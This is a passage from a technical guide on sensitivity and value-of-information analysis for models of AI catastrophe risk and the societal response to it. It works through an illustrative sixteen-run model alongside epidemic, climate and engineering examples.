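Thresholds carry over too, but there is little evidence about them. CovidSim has a trigger, which its analysts kept fixed, and Lu and Borgonovo's model has an intervention date. Neither DICE analysis has a trigger. Butler and colleagues used fixed schedules of emission cuts, while Anderson and colleagues recalculated the best policy in each run. If the response starts on a set date, a hazard that begins twice as high is still twice as high when the response arrives. With a trigger, society reacts sooner to a hazard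 that starts higher, and the starting level drops out of the formula above. A ranking from a model with a fixed date could therefore overstate how much the starting level matters in a world that reacts to danger.

Epidemic models differ most from AI catastrophe models in the data available. Epidemiologists can fit growth rates, delays and the effects of restrictions to past outbreaks, so a range of 10 percent around an estimate can be reasonable. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or a society's full response to the threat of one. DICE is a closer comparison because its influential damage exponent describes warming beyond anything economists have measured. Data can also show that a model's ranges are too narrow, as the UK's death count did for CovidSim, but no comparable record exists for testing an AI catastrophe model.

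## From ranking to decision

A first-order index measures how much the estimate of risk would narrow if we learned an input's true value. A narrower estimate is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change what they do. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Switzerland choosing among three sites for storing nuclear waste. An input can have a large effect on the probability that erosion will expose the waste, yet leave the choice of site unchanged. Another input with a smaller effect might change the choice, and would then be the better one to study.

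### The value of learning one input

The expected value of partial perfect information measures how much learning an input would improve a decision. The information is perfect because the decision-maker learns the input exactly, and partial because the other inputs remain uncertain. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the loss from each option over all the inputs, and note the lowest average.
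2. Repeat this for each possible value of the input in question, keeping the input at that value.
3. Average the lowest losses from step 2, weighted by the probability of each value, and subtract the result from the loss in step 1.

In symbols, where L(a) is the loss from option a,

Vᵢ = minₐ E[L(a)] − E[ minₐ E[L(a) | Xᵢ] ]

The expected value of perfect information equals the probability that the information changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does. It is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. Felli and Hazen (1998) proposed it as a sensitivity measure for medical decisions in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*.

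Suppose that a catastrophe in the sixteen-run model causes a loss of 100 units, and that a measure costing 45 units would remove the risk completely. The average risk is 49.4 percent, so the expected loss without the measure is 49.4 units. This is more than the measure costs, so a decision-maker who knows nothing more should take the measure.

If they learned that the response would be strong, the average risk would fall to 41.5 percent, and skipping the measure would save about 3.5 units. If they learned that the response would be weak, they would take the measure as planned and gain nothing. Each case has a probability of one half, so learning the response's strength is worth 1.76 units. The same calculation gives 1.73 units for the trigger.

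Learning that the lag is only one year lowers the average risk to 45.8 percent, which is still above the 45 percent threshold. The decision-maker takes the measure whatever the lag turns out to be, so learning the lag has no value for this decision. The same is true of the form, even though the lag and the form each explain 7 percent of the variance.

These results depend on what the measure costs:

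| Cost of the measure | Best choice without learning | Strength | Trigger | Form | Lag | All four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | take it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.94 |
| 45 | take it | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 48 | take it | 3.26 | 3.23 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 5.18 |
| 55 | skip it | 1.19 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 |

If the measure costs 48, learning either the lag or the form is worth more than one unit, because good news about either would make the measure too expensive. At a cost of 40, learning even the strength alone is worth nothing, although the strength explains 34 percent of the variance.

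Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, study the same kind of decision for an engineer who can either strengthen a structure or accept the risk that it fails. Information is worth most when the probability of failure is close to the cost of strengthening divided by the cost of failure. That ratio can also change how the inputs rank by the value of learning them. In their example of a loaded column, the axial force ranks second of four inputs when the ratio is 0.01 or 0.1, but last when it is 0.001.

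An input with a value of zero on its own can still be worth learning together with another. With the measure at 45 units, learning the lag and the form together is worth 0.80, because a short lag and an immediate response bring the average risk down to 41.8 percent. Learning both the strength and the trigger is worth 4.04, which is more than the sum of their separate values and nearly as much as learning everything. A pair can also be worth less than the sum, for example when either input alone would be enough to change the decision.

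### When the value equals the Sobol index

Suppose a forecaster must report one number as the risk, and the penalty is the square of the error. The best choice is the mean of Y, which gives an expected penalty of Var(Y). After learning Xᵢ, the forecaster reports the mean of Y given Xᵢ, and the expected penalty is E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)]. The value of learning Xᵢ is the resulting drop in expected penalty, which equals the variance of the main effect of Xᵢ. Dividing this variance by Var(Y) gives the first-order index.

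In *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis of complex models*, Oakley and O'Hagan (2004) use this result to justify choosing research topics by first-order index when all inputs cost the same to learn. They see no comparable use for the total index. They also warn that the best two inputs to learn together are not always the two with the largest first-order indices.

Even in pure forecasting, a variance-based index suits only some tasks. *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* (Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues, 2018) considers the time until a critical event whose hazard is a known base rate plus two uncertain additions. The second addition accounts for 19 percent more variance than the first, but learning it is worth 11.5 percent less to a forecaster who reports a full probability distribution and is scored on its accuracy.

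### Does a high index mean a high value?

The value of learning an input depends on how uncertain the decision is, as well as on the input's importance and uncertainty. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, looks for drivers that are both important for a policy area and uncertain, and treats this as matching the concept of value of information. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* also considers the uncertainty of the decision. Tadepalli recommends measuring efficiency growth first, but to improve a forecast rather than to make a policy choice, so a first-order index is a reasonable guide for that recommendation.

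When one option has a fixed cost and removes all the risk, as in the choice above, learning an input is worth at most half the standard deviation of its main effect. This limit is 1.8 units for the lag and 4.0 for strength, whatever the measure costs. A low first-order index therefore shows that learning the input alone can't be worth much, but a high index doesn't guarantee that it is worth a lot.

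The two rankings can also disagree. Suppose the average risk is 50 percent and the measure costs 40 units. Learning input A would change the estimate to 43 or 57 percent, with equal probability. Learning input B would change it to 25 percent one time in twenty and to 51.3 percent otherwise. B explains a third less variance than A, but learning B is worth 0.75 units and learning A is worth nothing, because only learning B can bring the estimate below 40 percent.

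The limit no longer applies when several options have uncertain losses. In an example by Straub and colleagues, a planner chooses among three systems, similar to flood protection, that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. The middle one is best on current information. The capacity of the cheapest system has no effect on losses under the middle one, so its Sobol index for those losses would be zero. Yet learning that capacity is worth 459,000 euros, more than learning any other input, because the planner could save money by switching to the cheapest system if it proved strong enough. An analyst who studies only the middle system would miss the value of this information.

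Older methods can mislead in the same way. In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), Felli and Hazen reexamined a published analysis of the choice between treatments for a throat cancer. The decision had originally appeared sensitive to five inputs, but learning the true value of any one of them was worth less than 1.2 percent of the expected benefit. The input most worth learning, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, was not among the five.

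### What a real study is worth

Real research rarely reveals an input exactly. Suppose a study of the response's strength gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. If its result is a strong response, the average risk is 0.8 × 41.5 + 0.2 × 57.4 = 44.7 percent, just below the measure's cost of 45. The study is therefore worth only 0.17 units, a tenth of the value of learning the strength for certain. If it were right less than 78 percent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because neither result would change the decision. Measured by squared error, the 80 percent study would be worth 36 percent as much as learning the strength for certain.

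Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, recommend comparing this smaller value with the cost of the study. They provide software for calculating the value of both perfect and imperfect information.

An analyst can estimate the value of learning an input from existing random runs if they include the loss under every option. The simplest way is to bin the runs by that input, as for a first-order index, and choose the option with the lowest average loss in each bin. But if the bins are small, some options will have the lowest average by chance, which inflates the estimate. Straub and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve and use it only to choose the option, then calculate the gain from the losses in the runs.

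### Inputs to learn and inputs to set

The value of information assumes that the decision-maker can learn an input's value but not change it. But someone often has partial control over features of a societal response, such as its lag. A government may be able to shorten the lag by preparing emergency powers in advance, while an outside research group can only try to predict it.

Before counting the cost of making the change, choosing an input's value is worth at least as much as learning it, because learning gives the average benefit over all the values the input might have, while choosing gives the benefit of the best one. In the sixteen-run model, a government that could guarantee a strong response would have an expected loss of 41.5 units without the measure, which saves 3.5 units, twice the value of learning the response's strength. This comparison assumes that changing the input changes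 the risk.

An analyst should therefore not give an input a probability distribution if the decision-maker sets it. It is better to run a separate analysis for each setting, because the choice can change what is worth studying. These are the first-order indices if the government chooses the lag:

| Lag chosen | Average risk | Strength | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45.8% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
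| 3 years | 53.0% | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Strength matters most if the government prepares to act within a year, and the trigger matters most if it doesn't.

Some inputs are beyond both research and control. In the protection example, knowing the greatest future load on the system would be worth 1.88 million euros, about twice as much as learning everything else. But much of that load depends on chance events that haven't happened yet, so Straub and colleagues leave it out of the ranking and average over it instead.

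### Which inputs lead to bad outcomes

Factor mapping starts from an outcome, such as a risk above 50 percent, and looks for the input values that produce it. Osidele and Beck, in *An Inverse Approach to the Analysis of Uncertainty*, describe such methods as working backward from a prescribed endpoint.

Monte Carlo filtering, which the environmental scientists George Hornberger and Robert Spear developed around 1980, is the simplest version. The analyst runs the model with random inputs, sorts the runs by whether the outcome occurred, and compares the input values in the two groups. If an input has the same distribution in both groups, it doesn't separate them on its own. For inputs with many values, the usual measure of the difference is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

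With a threshold of 50 percent, the sixteen runs split as follows:

| Input value | Share of the 5 safer runs | Share of the 11 riskier runs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 100% | 27% | 73 |
| 4% trigger | 80% | 36% | 44 |
| 1-year lag | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Immediate form | 60% | 45% | 15 |

A strong response is necessary but not sufficient for a risk below 50 percent. The three riskier runs with a strong response all combine the 12 percent trigger with a long lag, a gradual form or both. The table can't show this pattern because it compares one input at a time.

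Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out scenario discovery in a 2010 paper. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes the method's purpose as finding the future conditions in which a policy may fail, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. The analyst fixes a policy, runs the model over many combinations of inputs, and looks for simple rules that describe which combinations lead to failure. One common algorithm starts with the whole input space and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one edge, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures in what remains.

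A lecture on *Scenario discovery* lists three qualities of a good rule: high coverage (the share of all failures that the rule captures), high density (the share of cases within the rule that are failures), and ease of interpretation. Improving one can worsen another. If failure means a risk above 50 percent, the rule "the response is weak" has a density of 100 percent but covers only 8 of the 11 failures. Extending the rule to every case with a 12 percent trigger covers all 11 but lowers the density to 92 percent, because it includes one run that is not a failure.

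Density is the probability of failure in the cases a rule covers only if the inputs are sampled with realistic probabilities. An analyst who samples every range evenly can find out where a policy fails, but not how likely it is to fail.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to see whether a different reasonable choice would change the ranking. A complete report for the sixteen-run model could be as short as this:

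| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and scale | Probability of catastrophe within ten years, on the ordinary probability scale |
| Input ranges and probabilities | Two equally likely values for each input |
| Source of the ranges | Invented for illustration |
| Dependence | Inputs independent; also tested with correlations of −0.6 and 0.6 between an early trigger and a strong response |
| Forms considered | Immediate, and a gradual build-up over four years; neither one ends |
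| Inputs held fixed | Hazard growth of 0.02 per year |
| Sample size | All 16 combinations |
| Intervals | None, because there is no sampling error |
| Indices | First-order and total for every input |
| Code | The hazard formula and all sixteen results |

A real report should give the most space to the source of its parameter ranges. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2026) compared various methods on three simulators and found that their rankings were generally quite similar, but it describes the choice of ranges as critical for every method. For an AI catastrophe model, the report should name the experts or data behind each range and state whether the range is meant to cover 50, 90 or 100 percent of the possibilities.

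For a model that relies on random sampling, the report should also give the number of runs, the sampling method and an interval for each index. If the analyst used a surrogate, readers need its error on runs not used to fit it.

The code should come with the random seed and a table of every run's inputs and outputs. The table lets readers reweight the inputs within the ranges sampled or filter the runs at another threshold. If it also gives the result under each policy option, readers can calculate how much learning an input's true value would be worth, using their own estimates of what a catastrophe and its prevention would cost.
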